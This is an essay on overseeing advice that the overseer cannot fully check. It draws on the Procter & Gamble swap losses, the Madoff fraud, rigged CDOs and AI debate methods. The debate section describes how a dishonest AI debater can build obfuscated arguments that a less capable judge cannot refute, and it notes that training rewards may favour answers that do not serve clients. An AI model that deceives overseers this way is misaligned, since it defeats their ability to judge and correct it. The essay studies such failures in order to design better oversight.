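# How to oversee AI advice too complex to check: lessons from complex derivatives and the regulation of financial advice

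## The problem, and the Procter and Gamble swaps of 1993

Overseeing advice means judging whether a recommendation, or the adviser behind it, deserves trust. This is hard when the person deciding cannot follow the reasoning. Patients and litigants have long been in that position, and AI systems that advise on money, medicine and law are putting many more people in it. Finance has an unusually full record of the problem because the sums were large enough for people who lost money to sue and for regulators to investigate. One of the best-documented cases concerns two contracts that the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) bought from the New York bank Bankers Trust in the winter of 1993–94.

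### The contract and its formula

Both contracts were swaps. In a swap, two parties exchange payments over a period. In the simplest case, one pays a fixed rate of interest and the other pays a varying rate. They calculate the interest on a notional amount, a sum that never changes hands. A swap is one kind of derivative, a contract whose payments depend on the value of something else, such as an interest rate or a currency.

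Feikens (1996), in *Procter & Gamble Co. v. Bankers Trust Co*, the opinion he wrote as the federal judge in the later lawsuit, set out the terms of the first swap, which the parties agreed on 2 November 1993. Bankers Trust would pay P&G 5.30 percent a year for five years on a notional $200 million. P&G would pay the going rate on commercial paper (the short-term debt of large companies) less 0.75 of a percentage point. For the last four and a half years P&G would also pay a "spread", an extra rate that the parties would fix once, on 4 May 1994. The spread depended on the yield of five-year US Treasury notes and the price of thirty-year Treasury bonds, hence the contract's name, the "5s/30s" swap:

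Spread = the greater of zero and [98.5 × (5-year yield ÷ 5.78%) − price of the 30-year bond] ÷ 100

The judge's version of the formula has no floor at zero. Matsa (2013) includes the floor in *Homework Assignment 6*, a finance exercise that gives the same formula in a slightly different form. Matsa also gives the conversion of the thirty-year yield into the price of a bond with a 6.25 percent coupon, which a reader needs to use the formula. Bond prices fall when yields rise, so a general rise in interest rates hurt P&G twice, because the first term in the bracket grew while the price subtracted from it shrank.

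Calculating the formula at the trade date requires two yields. Convex Trade's *5-Year Note Auction High Yield in 1993* lists 4.81 percent for the five-year note at the 27 October auction. Convex Trade's *30Y Treasury Yield in 1993* lists 5.78 percent for the thirty-year bond in mid-October and 6.35 percent at the end of the year, so 6.0 percent is a reasonable figure for early November. The January averages come from the Federal Reserve (1994), and the May averages come from a later Federal Reserve release (1994). One digit of the January thirty-year figure is uncertain.

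| | Early November 1993 | January 1994 | May 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year yield | 4.81% | 5.09% | 6.78% |
| 30-year yield | about 6.0% | about 6.29% | 7.41% |
| 98.5 × (5-year yield ÷ 5.78%) | 81.97 | 86.74 | 115.54 |
| Price of the 30-year bond | 103.46 | 99.46 | 86.11 |
| Difference ÷ 100, as a rate | −21.5% | −12.7% | +29.4% |
| Spread P&G would pay | 0 | 0 | 29.4% |

At the November rates, the formula gives a result far below zero, so P&G would have borrowed at 0.75 percentage points below the commercial paper rate, saving $1.5 million a year. At the May rates, it would have owed an extra 29.4 percent a year on $200 million, or about $59 million a year until late 1998.

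This swing came from leverage, the factor by which a contract multiplies a movement in the underlying rate or price. If both yields rose by one percentage point, the result of the formula rose by roughly 30 points, about 17 from the five-year yield and 13 from the falling bond price. A rise of about 0.7 of a point in both yields was therefore enough to use up the cushion of 21.5 points. In January 1994, when about two-fifths of the cushion had already gone, the parties amended the contract to move the date for fixing the spread to 19 May and raise P&G's discount to 0.88 of a point until then.

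### The loss, the ruling and the settlement

Interest rates began to rise on 4 February 1994 after more than three years of almost continuous decline. Ten days later P&G signed a second swap, on German rates. P&G received a premium of one percentage point for the first year. In exchange, it agreed to pay a spread if the four-year German swap rate moved outside a band of 4.05 to 6.01 percent at any time in that year. The spread would be ten times the amount by which the rate exceeded 4.50 percent at the end of the year. At a final rate of 6.1 percent, just outside the band, P&G would have owed a spread of 16 percentage points.

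According to P&G, the bank told the company on 22 February that at that day's rates it would pay 4.5 percentage points above the commercial paper rate on the first swap, or more than $40 million over the contract's life (Holland, Himelstein and Schiller, *The Bankers Trust Tapes*, 1995). When P&G asked how the bank had calculated this, it learned that the figure came from a proprietary pricing model, which the bank would not disclose. P&G locked in its rates on both swaps by April, before the dates for fixing the spreads. On 12 April it announced a pre-tax loss of $157 million (The CFO, *Treasury has 7 12 will swap for 6mth libor*, 1999).

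P&G later put its total extra cost at $195.5 million. The German swap accounted for $65 million of that, according to American Banker's *Judge Denies Award In Derivatives Suit Against Bankers Trust*. The remaining $130 million matches what P&G originally sued for in October 1994, according to American Banker's *BT Is Sued for $130M by P&G in Swaps Deal*. Spread over four and a half years, ignoring discounting, $130 million is about 14 percentage points a year on the notional amount. The early exit cost about half of what P&G would have lost at the May rates.

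Feikens ruled on the main legal questions in May 1996, days before the trial was due to start. P&G had argued that the bank owed it a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the client's interests before its own, because the company had trusted the bank, shared confidential information with it and relied on its expertise. Feikens held that even if all this was true, the two were counterparties in a business relationship, and the bank's superior knowledge did not make it a fiduciary. But he found that the bank had a duty to disclose material information, both before the deal and during it. As he read New York law, such a duty may arise when one party has superior knowledge, the other cannot readily obtain it, and the first knows that the second is acting on a mistaken belief. He thought the bank should provide, among other things, sensitivity tables, spreadsheets on volatility and documents on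 how the five-year and thirty-year securities moved together.

Commentators disagreed about who had won. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in American Banker's *What Did the BT-P&G Judge Really Say?*, concluded that large, sophisticated companies need little fiduciary protection. American Banker's *Derivatives Ruling Left Much Unresolved* pointed out that the fraud claim had survived and that the duty to disclose had made it stronger. P&G would still have had to prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

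The parties settled that same month without a jury verdict. P&G agreed to pay $35 million of the $195 million it owed and to give up between $5 million and $14 million of gains on a separate contract, according to American Banker's *P&G Settlement a Huge Victory for Derivatives*. A trial would have meant playing the bank's recorded telephone calls in open court. The two companies seemed to describe the settlement differently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Procter & Gamble Reaches Accord With Bankers Trust*.

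Courts have since given the duty to disclose less force. In *Societe Nationals D'Exploitation Industrielle Des Tabacslumettes v. Salomon Bros. International Ltd* (1998), another dispute over swaps, the Appellate Division of the Supreme Court of the State of New York declined to adopt Feikens's account of New York law. The judges thought he had been too quick to rule out a relationship of trust between businesses, but they found no such relationship in this case, and no duty to disclose based on the dealer's greater knowledge. A later decision of the same court went further against clients. Morgan Lewis' *New York Appellate Division Clarifies Requirements for a Fraud Claim by a Sophisticated Investor* explains that a sophisticated company cannot claim that it reasonably relied on a statement if due diligence would have exposed the truth. The law thus leaves much of the checking to the client,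 which is sensible only when the client can check.

### Could Procter & Gamble have checked?

Bankers Trust maintained that P&G could understand the swaps. P&G had $5 billion of long-term debt and, as of June 1993, held derivatives tied to assets worth more than $6 billion. The bank produced a transcript from October 1993 in which one of its staff apparently showed a P&G treasury employee how to calculate the rate on the coming swap. It also cited memos by three P&G employees, which it said proved that the company knew by mid-February that its rate was climbing. The bank took handwritten notes, apparently by P&G's chief executive, as a sign that the company had chosen to take more risk, though P&G said the notes concerned other matters. Holland and colleagues add that P&G acknowledged a breach of its internal procedures and reassigned two employees and its treasurer.

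This is a serious defence, and the table above supports part of it. Anyone who can price a bond can work out what the swap would cost at a given pair of yields. A treasury department could have seen the danger in an afternoon by running the formula with both yields one percentage point higher.

The formula does not give the value of the contract before the date for fixing the spread. Traders call an estimate of that value a mark. It depends on how likely the yields are to reach the dangerous region, and so on their volatility and how closely they move together. P&G told the court that its swap amounted to a plain swap with a put option inside it. In effect, the company had sold insurance against a fall in bond prices, and the discount on its borrowing was the premium. An insurer has a liability even in a year without claims, which explains why leaving the contract would have cost P&G money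 almost from the first day, when the formula still came out more than 20 points below zero. P&G says it learned this only in April 1994, from the bank's charts. It also claimed that the bank's model at times showed the exit cost rising while interest rates fell. P&G's staff had learned to compute a payment in the lesson of October 1993, but to judge whether $1.5 million a year was a fair price for the risk, they needed a model of their own or a second bank with one.

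### Principals, advisers and overseers

The principal, or client, is the person or organization that the advice is meant to serve and that bears the result. The adviser is the person, firm or AI system that recommends a course of action. The overseer is whoever must judge the advice or the adviser. This may be the client, a manager, a regulator, or the people who train an AI system.

In litigation these roles are less clear. Lawyers also use "principal" for a party that trades on its own account, and Bankers Trust used it that way when it said that it had been "dealing with not for P & G". Yet The CFO observed that the bank had worked hard to present itself as a financial adviser. Feikens thought its representatives "came close to giving advice" but that P&G itself made the decisive judgment about where interest rates would go. The US commodities regulator, however, treated the bank's relationship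 with another client, Gibson Greetings, as advisory in a settled order of December 1994. (By then the bank had also reached an agreement with the Federal Reserve about its leveraged derivatives.) For an overseer the conduct matters more than the legal label, because a party that proposes a course of action to someone who cannot fully assess it is acting as an adviser, regardless of the contract's terms.

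Economists call this kind of advice a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Car owners who pay for a new gearbox, for example, may never learn whether the old one would have lasted. If interest rates had stayed low, P&G would have collected its discount for five years and had no reason to suspect that the swap was a poor bargain.

Lawmakers have responded with three main duties. Disclosure is a duty to tell the client specified facts about the advice, the product or the adviser's interests. Suitability is a duty to recommend only what fits the client's aims, means and capacity for loss. For the 5s/30s swap, the suitability question is whether a consumer goods company that wanted cheaper borrowing should have carried such a risk at all, however well it understood the terms. Fiduciary duty is the strictest of the three, and Feikens refused to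 impose it.

The collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, also recurs in the financial record. Its maker pools many debts and divides the payments from them into tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. Suppose a pool holds $100 million of mortgages. The junior tranche bears the first $10 million of losses, the middle tranche the next $20 million, and the senior tranche the last $70 million. If the mortgages lose $15 million, the junior investors lose all their money, the middle investors lose $5 million, or a quarter of theirs, and the senior investors lose nothing. The senior tranche loses money only if losses pass $30 million. The chance of that depends on how likely the borrowers are to default together, which no one can determine from a single mortgage file.

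### Why advice goes wrong, and why overseers cannot follow it

Advice can be bad because the adviser gains from giving it. Bankers Trust profited from selling the swap whether or not it suited P&G. Advice can also be bad because an adviser with no such motive makes a mistake, such as sincerely expecting rates to stay low in 1994. The two causes call for different remedies. Banning commissions does not correct an honest forecaster's faulty model, and testing forecasting skill does not reveal that a skilled adviser is steering clients toward the products that pay the adviser best. An AI system earns no commission, but its developers reward some answers over others in training, and the rewarded answers may not be the ones that serve the client. The system can also make mistakes. An overseer often cannot tell from a single piece of bad advice which cause was responsible.

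Overseers fail to understand advice for different reasons. Sometimes there is too much to read. Any competent analyst can assess one mortgage, but the pool behind a CDO may contain thousands, and the buyer has a few days. Similarly, when an AI agent rewrites a large program overnight, its reviewer can understand each line but doesn't have time to read them all. More readers, or a well-chosen sample, will reduce this problem.

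A gap of expertise is different because more time would not help. P&G's treasury staff could have studied the contract for a month and still been unable to value the option inside it. But the bank's specialists understood the product, and a rival dealer could have priced it for a fee. An overseer who lacks expertise can hire an expert, provided that the expert does not share the adviser's interests.

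The hardest gap is in comprehension, when even the most expert and patient person cannot follow the reasoning. An AI system may reach a recommendation through internal computations that its own developers cannot trace, or through an argument that no specialist can reconstruct. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" both for the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at the task and for the methods proposed to solve it. The problem includes volume and expertise, but comprehension sets it apart from ordinary supervision.

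Finance mostly faced gaps of volume and expertise. Some of its worst errors involved facts that nobody knew, such as how many American mortgages would fail at once, but people did the reasoning that led from an assumed default rate to the price of a tranche, and other people could retrace it. Finance therefore has a long record of remedies that rely on finding a better reader, but their value against a gap of comprehension is uncertain. Remedies that don't require anyone to follow the reasoning are more likely to carry over, such as checking an adviser's past recommendations against what happened and capping how much a client can lose on any one recommendation.

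## Sort the advice by how it can be checked

An overseer can sometimes confirm a claim without following the reasoning that produced it. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with the number 39,888,977. Finding its two prime factors by trying primes in order takes about 750 divisions. Checking that they are 5,683 and 7,019 takes one multiplication, and the checker doesn't need to know how they were found. For a thousand-digit product of two large primes, the multiplication is still quick, but the search would take longer than anyone could wait.

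It therefore helps to ask, before trying to understand a piece of advice, what kind of check it allows. Claims fall into four classes.

| Class | What the overseer does | Example from finance | Example from AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a certificate | Confirms the attached evidence | A payment worked out from a contract's formula | A proof that a program can check |
| Claims that events will settle | Waits and compares | A forecast of interest rates in June | A forecast of next month's sales |
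| Claims open to a consistency test | Compares the claim with known facts or with the adviser's other claims | A trading strategy that needs more options than exist | Two answers that cannot both be true |
| Claims with no cheap check | Asks for the advice in another form, or judges the adviser instead | An assurance that nobody has rigged a set of CDOs | A long argument with a flaw that nobody can find |

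A certificate is evidence attached to a claim that lets someone confirm it easily, without repeating the work. One recommendation usually contains several classes of claim. In the Procter & Gamble swap, anyone could recompute the payment at given yields, and whether rates stayed low would become clear over time. When the company complained that the exit cost sometimes rose while interest rates fell, it was testing whether the bank's model was consistent. There was no certificate for the claim that the price was fair.

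### Certificates and what they leave out

In October 2026 AI systems settled a well-known question in computer science and supplied certificates with the answer. The question concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle made of many conditions, each requiring at least one of three yes-or-no variables to take a stated value. Anyone can check a proposed solution by going through the conditions, so a solution is its own certificate. Finding one looks much harder, because n variables allow 2ⁿ combinations. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method for solving 3-SAT needs time that grows like 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero.

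OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm. It published the proof with a version for Lean, a program that mechanically checks each step of a formal proof. Two days later the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but considered the hypothesis "toast". By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, and a month later Cook reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also with a Lean version. The paper's web page labels the text as mainly AI-generated and lists human understanding as "some parts". Mathematicians could therefore rely on the result before anyone fully understood the original argument.

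Before they had the proof checker Lean, mathematicians often relied on results they did not understand, but with weaker grounds for doing so. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls giving up on fully understanding the original proofs of some major theorems in his own field. He trusted the authors, and other readers who he hoped had been through the details. Lean removes the need for that trust, at least for the steps of the proof.

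Even when Lean has checked a proof, someone still needs to read the theorem. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement someone typed in, and Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) warns that this may differ from what people had in mind. Suppose an adviser proves that a portfolio can never lose more than 5 percent, but the formal statement measures losses by monthly averages. The client can still lose 20 percent in a week, even though the proof is valid.

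Somebody has to check, for every certificate, that the formal statement matches the original problem. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on 6 October 2026, 42 percent came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days later, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). For the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Szeider compared the Lean statement with the intended result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found it correct, although it gives a slightly weaker speed than the paper does.

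Szeider also calculated that the new algorithm tries all the combinations on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. An adviser who cited the refutation as a reason to buy new scheduling software would have a valid certificate for a true theorem, but the theorem would have no bearing on the purchase. The overseer still has to judge relevance, which requires some knowledge of the client's problem but can be done without understanding the proof.

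A missing certificate is not always a bad sign, because certificates can be hard to produce. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a step that is very complicated to prove in Lean, though it is so obvious that the blog's earlier account of the proof left it out. The post was meant to explain why one of OpenAI's October results had no Lean proof, but OpenAI released one before the post appeared, so such proofs may quickly be getting easier to produce.

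Financial advice can rarely be proved correct, but parts of it can be checked in simpler ways. A client can recompute a fee from the contract. A custodian, the institution that holds securities for investors, can confirm that the securities listed in an account statement exist.

### Waiting, and testing for consistency

A client can check some claims without a certificate by waiting to see what happens. If an adviser says that rates will stay below 5 percent until June, the client will know by July whether that was right, and a long record of such forecasts shows how far to trust the adviser. Waiting works only if the answer arrives before the client has lost the money. The outcome must also be able to expose bad advice. If interest rates had stayed low, the outcome would not have shown that Procter & Gamble's swap was a bad deal.

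A consistency test gives an answer sooner. The overseer checks whether the claim could be true, given what else they know. The best-known example in finance is Harry Markopolos's case against Bernard Madoff, whose investment business turned out in December 2008 to be a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with new investors' money. Markopolos, a derivatives specialist in Boston, wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2000, 2001 and 2005, the last time under the title *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*.

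Madoff said that he bought shares in large companies and protected them with options on a stock index. Markopolos estimated that Madoff managed at least $20 billion. Protecting that much would have required more index put options than existed on the exchange. Markopolos also noted that Madoff reported only seven losing months in more than fourteen years, although the strategy should have lost money whenever the shares fell moderately. Neither argument required access to Madoff's books. The argument from option volumes was stronger because it came close to showing that the strategy was impossible at that scale, while the smooth returns were only very improbable.

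Markopolos could not tell from these tests what Madoff was doing. He thought a Ponzi scheme highly likely, but he also considered whether Madoff was trading illegally ahead of his brokerage customers. An adviser whose story fails a test can also add an explanation. Madoff claimed to buy options privately from dealers, which would explain why they did not appear on the exchange. But an explanation like this involves other parties, whom an overseer can ask.

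The SEC did not ask them effectively. Its Inspector General, H. David Kotz, reported in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) that the agency had received six substantive complaints and carried out three examinations and two investigations. In 2001 its New York office took one day to decide against pursuing Markopolos's complaint. In 2005 the enforcement staff discounted him because he was neither an investor nor an insider, and concentrated on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. Examiners in an earlier inquiry had drafted a request for independent trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.

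One request to the central securities depository would probably have ended the fraud. Kotz found that on 31 January 2005 Madoff's account there held less than $18 million of the relevant shares, while the statement of a single large client showed about $2.5 billion. The SEC's staff lacked the expertise to appreciate Markopolos's argument, but they could have compared these two numbers without that expertise. His analysis was useful mainly because it showed which numbers to request.

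Similar tests work on an AI system. An overseer can ask for the probability that a borrower defaults within five years and, in a separate conversation, within ten. If the first figure is higher, at least one is wrong. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a system's answers can be consistent and still wrong.

### When no cheap check exists

Arora and colleagues described a financial product that its seller can rig in public view without buyers having any feasible way to find out. They start from the "lemons" problem, which the economist George Akerlof set out in 1970. Suppose that a working used car is worth $1,000 and that one car in five is a worthless lemon. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $800, so the owner of a working car will sell only if she wants cash badly enough to give up $200, which is called the lemon cost.

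CDOs ought to reduce the risk that buyers face when the bank knows more than they do. The shorter 2011 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* gives the example of a bank with 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million or nothing. The buyer takes a senior tranche with a claim on the first $80 million, and the bank keeps the rest. If 15 percent of the borrowers are expected to default rather than 10 percent, the expected value of the mortgages falls by $5 million, but that of the senior tranche falls by only about $0.15 million, provided that the defaults are independent. The buyer therefore has little reason to fear what the bank knows about the default rate. Peter DeMarzo had proved a general result of this kind for a bank that sells one CDO.

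In Arora and colleagues' model, the bank sells many CDOs and chooses which loans go into each. The loans belong to classes, such as mortgages in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Every loan in a bad class defaults, while each loan in a good class defaults with probability one-half, which is unrealistic but keeps the mathematics simple. Only the bank knows which classes are bad, but everyone can see which classes each CDO draws on.

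This information forms a two-sided graph, with a row of dots for the CDOs, a row below it for the asset classes, and a line from each CDO to every class from which it holds a loan. The lines form a random pattern if the bank assigns loans at random. But if the bank packs the bad loans into a few CDOs, there will be far more lines between those CDOs and the bad classes than chance would produce, forming a dense subgraph that the paper calls a booby trap.

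A numerical example shows why a bank would want to concentrate bad loans in a few CDOs. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a summary by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), uses 1,000 CDOs and 1,000 asset classes. Suppose also that 50 classes are bad, and that each CDO holds 100 loans from different classes and pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 default. If loans are assigned at random, a CDO contains about five bad ones, and four or five of the 1,000 CDOs fail. If the bank instead puts 40 bad loans into each of 50 CDOs and spreads the rest evenly, each rigged CDO should have about 70 defaults. About 44 of those 50 then fail, bringing the total to about 46. The loans are the same, but about ten times as many CDOs fail, and the buyers have paid a price that assumed random assignment.

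A buyer with unlimited computing power could catch the bank without knowing which classes are bad. For every possible set of 50 classes, the buyer would look for a group of CDOs in which that set is over-represented. There are about 10^85 such sets, so no real buyer can do this.

A real buyer would look for shortcuts, and in this example it is enough to count the classes that each pair of CDOs shares. Two ordinary CDOs have about 10 classes in common, while two rigged ones have about 36. A laptop can compare all 499,500 pairs. To hide from this and the other known methods, the bank must limit the rigging. The paper's condition is that (md²/n)² must be far smaller than MD²/N, where m of the M CDOs are rigged, each rigged CDO has d bad loans, n of the N classes are bad, and every CDO holds D loans. In the example the first quantity is 2.56 million and the second is 10,000. To meet the condition,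 the bank could rig at most three CDOs.

For traps within such limits, the paper relies on the planted dense subgraph assumption, under which no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random graph from one with a planted dense subgraph. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only as a power of the size of the problem. Nobody has proved the assumption, but the best known algorithms fail in the relevant range, and cryptographers have proposed a code that depends partly on it.

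The difficulty also hurts honest banks. If an insider names the rigged CDOs and the bad classes, anyone can count the lines between them and confirm the accusation. But nobody knows a short proof that a graph contains no rigged CDOs. An honest bank therefore has no quick way to show that it has not cheated, and cautious buyers will pay every bank as if it had.

### What the trap costs, and how far the result reaches

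The paper gives formulas for how much n bad asset classes cost two kinds of buyer. The figures in the table ignore constant factors and assume four times as many asset classes as CDOs, with 100 loans in each CDO. A binary CDO pays all or nothing, as in the example above. A tranched CDO passes losses on gradually, as most real ones do. A CDO-squared is a CDO made from other CDOs.

| Product | Buyer who can rule out a trap | Buyer who cannot |
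|---|---|---|
| No CDO | n | n |
| Binary CDO | n × N/(M√D) = 0.4n | n × √(N/M) = 2n |
| Tranched CDO | n × N/(MD) = 0.04n | n × √(N/(MD)) = 0.2n |
| Binary CDO-squared | close to 0 | N/4, almost the whole payoff |
| Tranched CDO-squared | close to 0 | n × √(N/(MD)) = 0.2n |

The result is a proof that complexity can make binary derivatives worse than useless, though it is often summarised as applying to derivatives in general. An ordinary tranched CDO still leaves the buyer better off than no CDO, even if it contains a trap, but by less than it should. Arora and colleagues reply that real losses can be abrupt, because a first small loss may trigger a downgrade and a collapse in price.

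Buyers cannot always detect the trap afterwards from their losses. If every loan in a bad class defaults, they can identify the bad classes and then find the trap. But if default rates run from 20 to 80 percent in good classes and from 50 to 80 percent in bad ones, half of the good classes look just like bad ones, and the bank can blame chance. The proof that finding the trap stays hard in this situation applies only to a modified version of the model, so this part of the argument is less secure.

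It is unclear how much of this happened before 2008. Boaz Barak, one of the paper's authors, acknowledged in a comment on the CITP summary that he and his co-authors had not thoroughly studied actual derivatives. He also said that practitioners did not run the best detection algorithms and relied on simulations, which would miss a planted subgraph. Buyers at the time were therefore exposed to much cruder tricks. In 2010 the SEC alleged that Goldman Sachs had let a short-seller help select the mortgages behind a product called Abacus, even though the short-seller would profit if they failed. The buyers did not know how the bank had made the selection, and they lost almost $1 billion within months. They needed Goldman Sachs to disclose that information, which a better algorithm could not have supplied.

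The theory is more useful as a warning that even better-equipped overseers have limits. A buyer or regulator with a correct model of defaults, full transparency and powerful computers may still be unable to verify some products.

### Do the results of 2026 change this?

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not overturn the planted-subgraph assumption. The hypothesis was about whether the hardest cases of 3-SAT need exponential time, while the assumption is about whether an algorithm can be efficient, in the stricter sense above, on typical graphs. OpenAI's algorithm is faster than exponential but far from efficient in that sense. As Computational Complexity explains, it also gives nothing new for several other famous problems, because translating them into 3-SAT makes them too large. Some results on the worst-case difficulty of finding dense subgraphs, including one that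 Pasin Manurangsi published in 2017, lose their support because they depended on the hypothesis, but Arora and colleagues did not use them.

OpenAI's earlier release could have mattered more because it covered many problems. As of 7 October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of the headings mentions planted subgraphs or the closely related problem of planted cliques. The assumption therefore appears to stand, although the headings alone can't rule out that one of the results undermines it indirectly.

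It would be unwise to treat the difficulty of finding dense subgraphs as permanent. Specialists had built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years when it was disproved. A fast way of finding dense subgraphs would help the overseer, because buyers could use it to detect the traps.

### Change the form of the advice

*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2019) offers a remedy that does not depend on better detection. It is hard to check whether an arbitrary graph contains a dense subgraph, but mathematicians know how to construct graphs that contain none. Zuckerman proposes that a regulator prescribe such a graph, or that sellers adopt one to attract buyers. The seller may still put any asset in any position, and the buyer only has to compare the seller's list of CDOs with the chosen graph, line by line.

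The prescribed graph is an expander, in which any small group of assets reaches almost as many different CDOs as it has lines. Suppose each asset appears in 20 CDOs and ten assets are bad, so 200 lines connect the bad assets to CDOs. If any ten assets reach at least 190 different CDOs, then at most ten of those lines lead to a CDO that another bad asset has already reached. So at least 180 CDOs contain exactly one bad asset, and at most 20 of the 200 lines go to CDOs with two or more. Wherever the seller places the bad assets, it cannot concentrate them, and its gain from dishonest placement in this example is at most a tenth of what it could otherwise be.

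Buyers still bear the losses that bad assets would cause even if the seller placed them at random. The method also assumes that each asset appears in several CDOs, which is common for credit default swaps (contracts that insure a debt) but not for individual mortgages. Zuckerman leaves the CDO-squared as an open problem.

The guarantee is also weak at realistic sizes. For a million assets and a million CDOs, with each asset in 100 of them, the formula in Zuckerman's main theorem improves on having no protection only if there is a single bad asset. Most random assignments of assets to CDOs are much better than that, but nobody can efficiently certify that a given one is. As a practical compromise, Arora and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a trusted public authority generate the random assignment. If the authority does this after the seller has fixed the list of assets, the seller cannot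 keep trying until it gets a favourable result. Buyers would then face a very small risk of an unlucky draw, and could easily check that the seller had followed the assignment.

### The same difficulty in AI debate

Researchers have met a similar obstacle in debate, a method of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue before a less capable judge. They hope that a dishonest debater will lose because its opponent can point out the flaw in its argument. But after running debates between people about physics questions, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020) that a dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that neither side can say which one is wrong.

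Factoring again gives an example. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime and supports this with a thousand steps. In each step, the debater asserts that the number has no factor in a certain range. The opponent can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, so at least one step must be false. But the opponent would have to find a factor to identify the false step, and without one it can only tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument, and a judge who cannot follow the steps has no way to tell the two cases apart.

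A bank that rigs a CDO knows where the trap is, so a court could compel it to say. But the dishonest debater in an obfuscated argument may not know where the flaw is either, in which case questioning it will not help.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way round the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each of these is true. The prover must then dispute one of these estimates, and the debate continues on that point. The estimator does not have to find the flaw in an argument. If an argument has 100 steps and may contain a mistake, the estimator can give each step a probability of 99 percent. A prover that cannot tell which step is false cannot show that any of these figures is wrong. But if the steps are independent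 and the conclusion needs all of them, its probability is only 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

By the same arithmetic, a sound argument of 100 steps would fail if the estimator set the probability of each step slightly too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have to assume what they call stability, which means that small shifts in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. Under that assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

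We don't know how many true and important claims have stable arguments. A long mathematical proof isn't stable, since one false step can ruin it, but Lean can certify it instead. The case for a financial recommendation may be easier to make stable. An overseer could require the adviser to give several independent reasons and show that the recommendation still holds if any one of them is wrong. Like Zuckerman's prescribed graph, this requirement would exclude some good advice because it comes in a form that nobody can check.

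## Decide what the adviser must disclose

When a claim is hard to check, lawmakers usually require the adviser to tell the client more. The adviser can disclose the terms of a product, its risks, the adviser's own interests, or the reasoning behind the recommendation. Procter & Gamble had all the terms of its swap but not the bank's pricing model. An overseer who demands "full disclosure" without specifying what it must cover may get plenty of information about the terms and almost none about the risks, interests or reasoning.

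### A true formula that hid the leverage

In January 1994 Guillaume Fonkenell, a Bankers Trust trader in New York, designed a swap for the bank to offer to Indonesian companies. The Federal Reserve's *In the Matter of Guillaume Henri Andre Fonkenell* (2001) sets out what happened. The client would receive a fixed rate and pay a rate based on LIBOR, the benchmark for lending between large banks in London. If six-month LIBOR rose above 4.75 percent at any time in the first year, the client would also pay a spread:

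Spread = 10 × (6-month LIBOR − 3.75%)

Hogi Hyun, who marketed the bank's products in Southeast Asia, liked the idea but wanted to "hide the leverage". On recorded telephone lines, Fonkenell and another trader, Oliver Lu, discussed replacing the multiplier with a divisor. Fonkenell then sent Hyun a new version:

Spread = (6-month LIBOR ÷ 4.3125%) − 1

This formula contains no large number to alarm a client, but dividing by 4.3125 percent is the same as multiplying by 1 ÷ 0.043125, or about 23.2, so the spread equals 23.2 × (LIBOR − 4.3125%).

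| 6-month LIBOR | 10 × (LIBOR − 3.75%) | (LIBOR ÷ 4.3125%) − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| 6% | 22.5% | 39.1% |
| Increase for each further point | 10 points | 23.2 points |

Fonkenell had therefore changed the contract's terms as well as its wording. He had more than doubled the leverage, and the new spread was more expensive than the old one whenever LIBOR ended above about 4.74 percent. He had also raised the barrier to 5 percent, which made the client less likely to pay any spread.

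Hyun sent two Indonesian companies proposals with divisors of 4.3 and 4.5 percent. The proposals described the chance of LIBOR crossing the barrier as "very small" and included a table of outcomes that did not clearly show what would happen at higher rates. Rates rose sharply that year, and both companies lost heavily. Their disputes with the bank went to court and were settled.

The Federal Reserve's enforcement lawyers sought a $250,000 penalty against Fonkenell and limits on his future work. The Board dismissed the case in March 2001. It found no evidence that the formula had misled any customer and noted that such divisors were common at Bankers Trust and broke no rule. "A formula that accurately states the leverage factor cannot by itself be misleading," the Board wrote. Fonkenell had not written the marketing material, did not know who the customers would be, and expected them to receive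 a proper table of outcomes. He explained the phrase by saying that a marketer might want to discuss the whole trade without the client fixing on the leverage. Lu had settled four years earlier under the Federal Reserve's *In the Matter of Oliver Lu* (1997), paying $50,000 and accepting two years of restrictions without admitting anything.

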